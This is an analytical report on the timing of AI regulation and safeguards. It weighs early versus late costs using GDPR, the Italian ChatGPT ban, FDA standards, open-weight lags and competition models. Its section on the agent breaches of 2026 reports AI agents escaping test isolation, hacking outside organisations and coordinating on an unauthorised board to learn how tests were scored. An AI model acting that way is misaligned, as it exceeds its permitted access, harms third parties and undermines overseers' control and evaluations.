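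Users got some privacy in return. The usage-weighted share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from 57% to 47%, though part of that drop continued an earlier trend. Two other studies that Janßen and colleagues cite found that websites cut back on third-party services after GDPR, but only temporarily.

App launches started falling before the law took effect. An app earns revenue over several years, so developers deciding whether to build one consider rules that are not yet in force. Giving companies long notice therefore does not prevent all the losses from acting early, because some begin when the government announces the rule.

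The size of GDPR's effect probably does not carry over to AI safeguards. GDPR applied to anyone who handled EU residents' data, including solo app developers, and 36% of the surveyed developers said they did not know the law's details well enough. If a duty applied to the few companies that train the most capable models, those companies would have legal departments to handle it. The duty would affect everyone else indirectly, through the products they could not build on those models. GDPR also did not come too early, since companies were already collecting the data it protects.

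### Losing a tool that people already use

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then about four months old, on the grounds that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code. Their main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download, on a given day.

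The chance that an Italian user who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a release fell by about half on the first two business days after the ban. The study found no effect on these users over the next three business days or on users without an affiliation, and none on total activity at any point. The abstract reports a 50% fall in developers' output, which is a stronger claim than the data allow. Before the ban, the chance that a user would publish a release on a given day was only about 2.4%, and the margin of error is consistent with a fall of 10% to 90%.

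Kreitmeir and Raschky think most of the lost time went on getting around the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, also found a rise in VPN searches, and estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. This may understate the effect of a ban that people couldn't evade, because the estimate includes developers who evaded this one. Developers also had a substitute, because the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology (*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, 2024).

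The ban placed little burden on people partly because it did not work very well. A restriction that people can easily get around burdens them little but also protects them little, so a low burden does not by itself mean a high loss ratio. A similar ban today would probably be a greater burden, because developers have widely adopted AI coding tools within a few years of their release, as Bengio and colleagues found.

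The US export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 went further than Italy's ban. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Users could switch to other companies' models, but they couldn't use a VPN to reach the two Anthropic models because those weren't running anywhere. If the stated danger was as slight as Mowshowitz argued, the restrictions had almost no benefit to offset the disruption.

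Most safeguards are much milder than a ban. For example, a developer might add a classifier, a second AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The classifier uses extra computing power and will also block some harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*.

Some invented numbers show how over-refusal affects timing. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95 of these and wrongly blocks one in every thousand harmless requests, or about 100,000 a day. Ignoring computing costs, R reaches 9 only if the benefit of stopping one dangerous request outweighs the harm of more than 10,000 wrongful refusals. That may well be true for help with a biological weapon, but it is unlikely for most fraud. With the same valuation, halving the rate of wrongful refusals raises R from 9 to 19 and moves the planning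 date in the running example from month 9 to month 6.8. Making a safeguard more precise is therefore a reason to introduce it sooner, even if estimates of the danger haven't changed.

### Rules that are hard to remove

A premature rule can cost several times more if it becomes entrenched. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit a month and AI never reaches the threshold it guards against. The rule costs 60 units if it is repealed after five years and 360 if it stays for thirty. If there is a 20% chance that AI never reaches the threshold, as in the second version of the running example, the expected cost of this outcome alone is 12 units in the first case and 72 in the second. By comparison, the total expected loss from planning for month 9 was about 26 units when AI was certain to cross the threshold eventually.

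Rules can be hard to remove because they name a particular technology, as with thresholds based on training computation, or because the agency that enforces them keeps expanding its work. The economist Robin Hanson made the second argument in September 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though the true figure could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. If costs keep falling tenfold a year, an ability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in three years. Hanson's range puts that figure between $37 million and $37,000. A government trying to control everyone with that ability would start with a handful of companies and soon have to watch thousands. Since there is no clear line between AI and other software, Hanson thinks the agency could end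 up overseeing most computing.

He thinks that exempting older abilities and regulating only the most powerful systems at any given time would not solve this. If the rules hold back the leaders, more and more followers catch up and fall under the same rules. He also objects to calling such a regime a "pause", because he sees little sign that researchers are close to controlling AI reliably, so regulators who wait for that could wait a very long time.

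However, his cost figures are for getting answers from AI, and the cost of training a new model from scratch may fall at a different rate. One reader also replied that much of the risk comes from careless mistakes made in haste, which slower companies could avoid with what they already know. If so, even a short restriction could achieve something, and it would be easier to end than a long one. Hanson allows that a bad enough problem can justify an unreliable and damaging remedy. His argument applies most strongly to rules that control who may have a given ability, and hardly at all to measures like training government staff to test models.

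The economist Tyler Cowen starts from a similar view of regulators. In a post of 22 October 2026, described in EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), he argued that AI can stay lightly regulated for now because much of the American economy ends up overregulated anyway, and overregulation will have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". He offered no data and did not say how much oversight would be too much. He had signed a statement, discussed at the Cato Institute, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, so his argument doesn't seem to depend on AI being unimportant.

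Too much regulation later does not make up for too little now, though Cowen writes as if it would. Excessive protection afterwards does not undo the harm people suffer in unprotected years, so on this report's definitions the two errors add up. A better version of the argument is that if a heavy rule will be permanent whenever it arrives, each year of delay avoids a year of burden. That is true, but *c_e* already includes that burden, and avoiding it still has to be weighed against the chance that the crossing comes during that year.

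Anton Leich, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same forecast. According to Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?*, he thinks regulation is inevitable because the public is turning against AI, and that delay will only produce worse rules. He wants people who favour AI to back moderate rules now, before rules are written in a panic. He and Cowen disagree about whether moderate early rules would replace heavier later ones, which would reduce the eventual burden, or merely give regulators a starting point, which would add to it.

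The June suspension fits Leich's account better. Officials had no statute made for the purpose, so they used a power meant for exports, and the outcome depended on private bargaining. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the build-up of such improvisations "regulatory debt". They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. The suspension was easy to lift for the same reasons, and it is only one case.

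Stanford economist John Cochrane opposes writing any rules for AI in advance. His essay "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax" appeared in a 2024 collection from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and *Cochrane's Law*, a newsletter post by chandsooran, quotes it at length. In those extracts, Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social effects of a new technology, from movable type to Twitter, so a regulator acting in advance has nothing sound to work from. He also argues that excessive fear has been damaging. He says that Europe effectively banned genetically modified food without evidence of harm, that similar bans are spreading to poorer countries and keeping out rice enriched with vitamin A, and that fear of small doses of radiation stopped the growth of nuclear power and made climate change worse. Finally, he argues that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors,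 and he accuses large technology firms of using fears about AI safety against start-ups and open-source developers.

His alternative is to regulate as experience accumulates. A safety regulator in 1910, he says, could not have written the rulebook for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. Early aircraft crashed one at a time, and engineers learned from each crash. Whether people can learn from AI failures in the same way depends on the size and speed of the first serious harm, and Cochrane's claim that "there has always been time to learn" is hard to reconcile with another of his examples. He believes that the Covid pandemic almost certainly came from an engineered virus, and concludes that this kind of research was what needed regulating. The origin of the virus is disputed, but if he is right, the world learned that lesson only after a pandemic. His list of bans covers only those he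 thinks went badly, so it shows that premature restrictions can do great harm but not how often they do. His more recent commentary, summarised in the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report*, takes the same view and treats AI as the latest in a series of inventions that disrupted work and made people richer.

The EU has since provided some evidence on whether legislators can correct a start date. Under the original AI Act, the duties on high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to EconoTimes, the first group of duties now starts on 2 December 2027 and the second on 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act, such as the duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI system,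 kept their original timetable.

The EU's legislators evidently concluded that they had set some dates too early, and they were able to change them, which counts against the strongest claims about entrenchment. But they acted so late that companies preparing for August 2026 must already have paid for much of the work. The Omnibus also left the high-risk duties in place, so it shows that the EU can postpone a rule but is weaker evidence that it can drop one. Another drawback of postponement is uncertainty, since a deadline that has moved once could move again. One developer in the GDPR survey had withdrawn several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear.

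### Why regulators may still act too early

Regulators may have reasons to restrict too early even when they know the costs. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that approving a bad drug is worse for the agency than rejecting a good one. When a bad drug kills people, newspapers can find the victims and blame the agency. When the agency keeps a good drug off the market, people also die, but nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved, so the commentary says they lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, also argues that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious.

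Both cite *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), which tries to work out how cautious the agency should be. The paper compares the harms of the two mistakes an agency can make after a clinical trial. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, and rejecting one that works leaves them with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both harms from US data on death and disability, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They used the same figure for side effects, 0.07 per patient, for every drug. The harm of going untreated ranged from 0.04 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer.

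They then looked for the combination of trial size and standard of proof with the lowest expected cost, assuming a new drug has an even chance of working. A larger trial makes both mistakes less likely, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays a good drug for everyone else. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of approval, whatever the disease.

Under the previous section's rule for yes/no decisions, approval is the better choice once the trial is over if the chance that the drug works exceeds 0.07/(0.07 + *h*), where *h* is the harm of going untreated. The last column of the table gives this threshold.

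| Disease | Harm of going untreated | Patients in each arm of the best trial | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Approve if the chance that it works exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | about 9% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | about 20% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | about 58% |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates that the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual limit is 2.5%, which is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version of the analysis, which covered 25 diseases, the usual limit was too strict for 20 and too lenient for five.

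Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would make the usual standard the right one. For a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, it would be a disease that affects about 17,500 people and does them harm of only 0.02. An agency that applies the standard to every disease acts as if approving a useless drug were three to four times as bad as rejecting a useful one. Under the costs they assign for pancreatic cancer, approving a useless drug is only about a tenth as bad as rejecting a useful one.

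The finding that the FDA is too lenient on prostate cancer depends on the size of the trial. With the same costs but a trial of the usual size, about 1,345 patients in each arm, the optimal chance of approving a useless drug would be about 4%, which is looser than the present standard. The problem is that the usual trial is too small. With 3.7 million patients affected, a bigger trial is worth the delay, and it would make both approving a useless drug and rejecting an effective one less likely.

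Approving a useless drug is like leaving a dangerous AI system unrestricted, and rejecting a good drug is like restricting a safe and useful one. The FDA's record suggests that a single standard for all cases will be too strict in some and too lenient in others, so using one R for every AI capability would probably repeat the mistake. The method is harder to apply to AI because the drug cost estimates draw on decades of hospital records, and nobody has similar data on what AI-assisted attacks would do or what a withheld model would have achieved. Isakov and colleagues also count only health costs and assume that every drug has the same side effects.

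The analysis also does not show that fear of blame explains the FDA's caution, because it does not examine officials' motives. Montazerhodjat and Lo's explanation for the 2.5% figure is that the designers of clinical trials borrowed it from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm. Habit and fear of blame could both contribute to the FDA's caution.

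With AI, blame can also push officials the other way. Italian developers complained online within days of the ChatGPT ban, and when a company has to switch off a model, its customers, investors and lawyers notice at once. Officials who take away something people already use will hear about it, which may help explain why the restrictions of June 2026 lasted only weeks. They are much less likely to hear complaints about a rule that stops people from building something, like the apps nobody launched after GDPR. So a premature rule is most likely to stay in place when most of the harm it does is to keep things from being made.

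## What safeguards cost when they come too late

The cost of a month's lateness, *c_l*, is harder to estimate than the cost of being early because it may change from one month to the next. Some harms spread on their own once they start, and some actions are irreversible.

### Harm that multiplies

The argument that the costs of delay multiply while the costs of early action only add up was first made about Covid-19. Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021), in *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, report that the United Kingdom had 13 confirmed cases on 24 February 2020, 677 on 9 March and 12,647 on 23 March. Closing the border on the first date could have curbed the epidemic if officials had also traced contacts. Two weeks later it would have done much less, and by 23 March almost nothing, because a few more infected travellers make little difference once the disease is widespread.

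Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first month without a safeguard causes 1 unit of harm and that the harm doubles each month after that. A three-month delay then causes 7 units of harm in total, and a six-month delay causes 63. If each month of acting too early causes 1 unit of harm, acting six months early causes 6, less than a tenth of the harm from acting six months late.

Courts usually ask whether a restriction is proportionate to the harm it prevents. Malcai and Shur-Ofry think courts should sometimes reverse this test, so that strict measures are easiest to justify while the harm is still small and uncertain. They would approve of New Zealand's lockdown, which began before anyone there had died of Covid-19. They are doubtful about Israel's second border closure in September 2020, when the country already had tens of thousands of active cases.

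By their reasoning, the harm from delay also has a limit. If a measure stops working once the harm has spread, delaying it further eventually makes no difference. A government that has waited too long to close its border should probably choose another measure instead of rushing to close it.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, which shares an author with the Covid paper, applies the argument to AI. Many products run on a few underlying models, so a flaw or a method of attack can affect all of them at once. Failures can also feed back on themselves. If AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on, a fault in either could spread to the other. These routes are plausible, but the argument depends on how fast harm from AI spreads, which the paper does not measure. The paper acknowledges that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe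 risks. Malcai and Shur-Ofry likewise reserve their reversed test for risks that multiply, threaten whole systems and move quickly.

Most AI-assisted fraud probably does not meet those conditions, since one victim does not make the next one more likely. The claim that early costs merely add up is also doubtful for some measures. The paper's example of early action is asking a developer for extra guardrails after worrying interim test results, which is a fairly small burden. But a rule that stops people from building products also prevents whatever others would have built on them, so its costs may multiply too.

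### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can add a filter later or switch the model off, but it cannot recall weights it has published, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. An open-weight release therefore resembles the single loss K in the hazard-rate rule. A rule against publishing a model above a dangerous threshold is too late once the model is available to download, whether the rule arrives a day or a year afterward.

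Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its index of abilities was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). For hacking skills, however, the gap seems to be shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

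The estimated gap varies with the test. On a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture, open-weight models trail by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers train with them in mind. If that applied to Epoch's index, its four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Standard comparisons also use simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

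Because open-weight models trail closed ones, a planner has two crossing dates to consider. In the running example, a closed model has an 18% chance of crossing the threshold within 12 months. The chance that an open-weight model does so is about 8% if the gap is exactly four months, and about 1% if it is eight. A rule on publishing weights may therefore be less urgent than a filter on closed models, even if being late with the rule would be worse. With a four-month gap and a loss ratio of 19, the rule should be in force by about month 11, two months after the filter would be needed at a loss ratio of 9.

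The same gap limits what a filter can achieve. If an unfiltered open-weight model of equal ability appears four months after the closed one, a filter on the closed model protects people fully for those four months and much less afterwards. A developer who adds the filter six months late misses most of its benefit, but the loss is only about four months of protection. Those months are valuable if people use them to fix the weaknesses that the new models can find. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to do this.

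Regulators may also be unable to hold back the open-weight models through one country's law, because the two that AISI singled out, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from Chinese companies. If they did succeed, people would lose some of the benefits of open models, which are easier to adapt to their own needs and to collaborate on, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

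The danger from a released model may fade even if nobody can recall it. Once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find, copies of it are less useful to attackers. A model's help with biological weapons would stay dangerous for longer, because vaccines and treatments take years to develop. A rule that arrives after the release of one dangerous model can still prevent the release of a more dangerous one.

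### An industry that outgrows its regulators

Delay can also make it harder to pass any rule, as an industry gains money, customers and political influence. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe this as regulatory debt, an idea they take from software, where each feature programmers add to badly written code takes more work than the last. Their main example is American privacy law. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed principles that included a ban on secret databases and a right for people to correct their own records. Congress applied them only to federal agencies. It then passed narrow laws in response to individual scandals, including one on video rentals after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. Meanwhile, large technology companies built their businesses on collecting personal data.

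AI companies already help shape the laws that will govern them. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. After critics objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

The size of the industry may not be what held privacy law back, though. Ramzanali and Lenhart themselves describe another reason, a turn against regulation in both parties that began in the late 1970s and also affected airlines, trucking and banking. The EU passed GDPR in 2016, when the same technology companies were already huge. AI companies have grown enormously since 2022, yet they face more law than they did then, including new duties in California and New York. If a rule is eventually passed, the losses from delay are the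 harm done in the meantime and the extra expense of changing established businesses. The losses can continue indefinitely only if the industry can block the rule permanently.

### The agent breaches of 2026

Several AI developers found in 2026 that their safeguards had failed to contain their own models. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August, an independent investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test was scored.

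Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. This was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and OpenAI, which had paused some of its training, called for mandatory national safety rules.

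Anthropic took longer to make its breaches public. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. Code from one model ran on 15 outside systems. The faulty tests dated back to April, so the earliest came to light at least three months later. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September and temporarily halted its external hacking tests.

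Setting an earlier date for isolation would not have helped in the July breaches, because the developers believed their agents were already isolated. They lacked a check that the isolation worked and a way of noticing quickly when it didn't. The response to a later incident was faster. When an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction on 20 September, the company stopped the run and reported the incident within five days, according to the Press Trust of India.

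So far, the delay looks correctable. The developers could still stop their agents, and the reports describe intrusions into computer systems, not deaths or lasting damage to infrastructure. But that is weak evidence about the next incident. The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's four make five breaches without a catastrophe. If each breach had a 45% chance of causing one, five in a row without one would still happen about one time in twenty. The true chance is probably far lower, because these agents seem to have been pursuing good scores rather than damage, but the record alone cannot establish that. The record also includes only the breaches that somebody noticed.

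### Late lessons and false alarms

Older technologies have a longer record. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies in which officials were slow to act on signs of danger. In the asbestos case, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned of the harm from the dust in 1898, but Britain completed its ban only in 1999. The report cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved about 34,000 victims and €19 billion. In 1965 the link between asbestos and a particular cancer was plausible but unproven.

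Asbestos diseases are not contagious, so the harm mostly added up rather than multiplying. Each year of use exposed more workers, and their illnesses appeared decades later, which helped prolong the delay in adopting safeguards. A long enough delay can therefore be extremely harmful even when the monthly harm does not grow.

One objection is that the agency's cases were ones in which the warning had proved right, and that a collection of warnings that proved wrong would make the opposite point. In the agency's second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner responded by reviewing 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They concluded that regulators had acted against a risk that wasn't real in only four of them: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight.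 In the other cases, they judged that the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, regulators had never acted on the alarm, or critics had misdescribed the case in some other way.

This is good evidence that critics of precaution often use bad examples, but it does not mean that only 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistaken. The cases came from critics' lists, not from a sample of all the rules that governments adopted on early evidence. The definition of a false alarm also excludes restrictions that do more harm than good even though the risk is real, as Cochrane believes happened with nuclear power. It also excludes rules against real dangers that arrive ten years later than expected, which is the error that a planner with a crossing date most needs to know about. Like Cochrane's list of harmful bans, the agency's cases cannot show how often precautionary rules are mistaken.

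In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action if delay may have irreversible consequences. They acknowledge that most experts who warn of this risk do not claim it is highly probable. The principle is a good reason to take a small chance of an enormous loss seriously, but it cannot determine which rules are worth adopting, because a grave threat does not guarantee a high R.

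### Why companies tend to be late

A company deciding when to release a model weighs its own gains and losses, but much of the harm from a dangerous release falls on other people. It may also fear that a rival will take its customers while it waits. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model how these two factors affect the release date.

The model has two periods. Everyone knows the probability that a product is unsafe. A safe product earns the firm 1 unit of profit in each period and also benefits consumers. An unsafe one causes a disaster as soon as it is released, which costs society *D* and the firm *L* in legal liability. The firm then withdraws it and the harm stops. A firm can release its product in the first period or spend that period on internal tests, which catch some unsafe products and never reject a safe one.

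When there is only one firm, the right liability makes it choose the date that is best for society. Choi and colleagues show that this liability is *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the harm a disaster does to society and *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit. If *D* is 60 and *C* is 5, the right liability is 10. A liability of 60 would make the firm too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but keep only a sixth of the benefit.

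Competition can bring the release forward even when liability is right. Suppose that each of two firms has a product with a 10% chance of being unsafe, that liability is 10, and that internal tests are perfect. Releasing in the first period then brings an expected loss of 0.1, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, and the firms learn nothing that testing would not have told them. If they decided together, both would wait. But a firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. If the two products tend to be safe or unsafe together, with a correlation of 0.8, the chance that both are safe is about 88%, and the result depends on the first mover's later share:

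- If it is above about 61%, releasing early pays whatever the rival does, so both firms rush.
- If it is between about 56% and 61%, releasing early pays only if the rival does so too, because the firms then split the first-period loss. Both may wait or both may rush, and Choi and colleagues attribute the rush to fear of missing out.
- If it is below about 56%, both firms wait.

The more alike the products are, the more likely both will be safe and compete later, which makes a head start more valuable. In this model, building many products on similar methods therefore encourages early release.

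Similar products can also have the opposite effect. If the two have exactly the same flaws, each firm can learn whether its own product is safe by watching its rival's. Suppose the chance of danger is 13%, liability is still 10, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give each firm these expected profits over the two periods:

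| | Rival releases in the first period | Rival waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm releases in the first period | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Firm waits and tests | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn 0.15 each. If both had released their products, they would have earned 0.22 each, because real use would have shown for certain whether the products were safe. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, with each firm hoping the other will release its product and reveal whether the products are safe.

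Too little entry hurts the firms but not always society. With the same consumer benefit of 5, society also prefers early release if a disaster causes harm of 60, but it is better off when both firms wait if the harm exceeds about 71. For catastrophic harms, the firms' reluctance to go first may protect everyone else, and the rush to release is the more worrying distortion. In the model's general case, firms tend to rush when the risk is moderate, to enter too little when it is higher, and to stay out when it is very high, which is also what they would agree to do.

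These results depend on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe product. A single firm with a liability of 10 and no useful tests would find immediate release profitable at any risk below about 17%. If it could not withdraw the product, the limit would be about 9%, because learning of the danger would no longer help it avoid harm in the second period. The model therefore suits a chatbot better than published weights, which cannot be recalled. Choi and colleagues propose public support for open-weight models to reduce the advantage of moving first, but this might slow the race between closed models while making some releases impossible to reverse. They add that direct rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act, may be necessary when governments cannot change the incentives enough.

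Companies cite competition as a reason for dropping safeguards. Qi (2026) recounts in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause if its safety measures lagged behind its AI systems' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals pressed on. This fits the models but does not test them, since a company might give the same reason for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

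Qi's own model, which is preliminary and not peer-reviewed, also predicts that rival firms release too early, and it casts doubt on requiring a wait between announcing an AI model and releasing it. Suppose firms would release after 12 months of work, and a government orders a three-month wait. If work has to stop at the announcement, firms announce at month 9 and still release at month 12, with three months' less development. Requiring each AI model to meet a minimum standard before release avoids this, because a firm gains nothing by announcing an unfinished one.

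The result no longer holds if developers can keep improving safeguards during the wait, or if outsiders use the time to find faults that the firm must then fix. Qi also assumes that a model becomes less harmful as it becomes more capable. That may be true of errors and unreliable answers, but dangerous capability thresholds exist because greater capability can also make a model more harmful. Three more months of development could make a model safer or push it past a threshold, depending on what the developer does in that time.

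## When it pays to wait for more information

A delay leaves people unprotected, but it can also bring information. A safety test may be about to finish, or a few more months of use may show whether criminals find a model helpful. Waiting makes sense only if the new information could change the decision and nothing too serious and permanent happens in the meantime.

### What a test result is worth

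Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is over a dangerous capability threshold, and has to decide whether to restrict it for the coming year. In this invented example, restricting a safe model causes a loss of 1 unit, and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted causes a loss of 9. Without more evidence, the expected loss is 0.8 if the developer restricts the model, since there is an 80% chance that it is safe, and 1.8 if it doesn't. The developer should therefore restrict it, as the 1/(1 + R) rule also implies.

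Suppose the developer can run a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 15% of safe ones. Out of 100 models like this one, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe, so the test flags 18 dangerous models and 12 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 60% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one has a chance of about 3%. If the developer restricts only the flagged models, the 12 needless restrictions cost 12 units and the two dangerous models the test misses cost 18. The average cost per model is then 0.3 units, compared with 0.8 without the test, so the test is worth 0.5 units per model. The developer should be willing to pay up to half the yearly cost of a needless restriction to have the result immediately.

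The same test is worth more or less depending on the loss ratio.

| Loss ratio R | Best choice without the test | Cost without the test | Cost with the test | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | leave unrestricted | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 4 | either | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 9 | restrict | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 19 | restrict | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 34 | restrict | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

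Evidence is worth most when the choice is close, which here means an R of about 4. When R is above 34, even the 3% chance that an unflagged model is dangerous is too high, so the developer should restrict the model whatever the test finds and has no reason to run it. For the gravest harms, a test is useful only if it misses very few dangerous models.

With R at 9, the test also becomes useless if it flags fewer than about 62% of dangerous models, because too many of the unflagged ones are then dangerous. This could well happen, since models are getting better at telling a test from real use. A developer that keeps trusting a test after models have learned to recognise it would do worse than one with no test.

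### What to do while the test runs

While a test runs, the developer must either leave the model unrestricted, at an average cost of 0.15 a month, or restrict it, at about 0.07 a month. This table gives the expected cost over the year if the developer follows the result once it arrives.

| Time until the result | Unrestricted until then | Restricted until then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 0.55 | 0.38 |
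| 4 months | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 12 months | 1.80 | 0.80 |

If nobody can lift the restriction once it is in force, the option in the last column is unavailable. The developer must then either restrict the model for the whole year, which costs 0.8, or wait unprotected, which costs less only if the result comes within four months. That limit grows in proportion to the length of the restriction, so waiting up to a year for the result would cost less than a three-year restriction.

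If the developer can lift the restriction, imposing it during the test is better than waiting without protection, however long the test takes. The developer has protection while the doubt lasts and loses nothing afterwards.

Most restrictions are somewhere in between. For a two-month test, restricting first is better if the restriction has at least a 60% chance of ending when the test finds nothing. Governments sometimes postpone or lift restrictions, as the EU did with its high-risk duties and the United States did with Claude Fable 5, but two cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. A developer restricting its own model has less to worry about because it can reverse the decision itself.

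If the developer had put the chance of danger at 5%, it should leave the model unrestricted while the test runs, because that would cost 0.45 a year and restricting it would cost 0.95. In general, people waiting for evidence should do whatever would be best if no evidence were coming, provided that they can undo it later.

### Option value

In the 1970s, economists studied the value of waiting in decisions about developing wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about the land's future value is a reason to delay development that can't be reversed. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

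For example, suppose a dam in a wild valley would bring 2 units of benefit this decade and 4 in the next. Without the dam, the valley is worth nothing this decade and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 in the next. Building the dam now brings 6 units, while committing now to preserve the valley brings 5 on average, so building is the better of these two plans. But by the next decade people will know what the valley is worth. A planner who waits can then build the dam if the valley is worth 0, gaining 4 units, and preserve it if it is worth 10. Waiting brings 7 units on average, so it is the best plan. The 2 units it adds over committing now to preservation are the *option value* of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open when one of the alternatives is permanent.

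The argument for waiting holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, stress that it applies equally to someone who cares only about average outcomes. It holds because more information is coming and only one of the choices leaves the planner free to use it.

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) applies the idea to legislation. Legislators cannot recover the cost of making a law that turns out to be useless, they are often unsure how much good a law will do, and they can usually pass it later. A proposed law may therefore be worth postponing even if its benefits exceed its costs.

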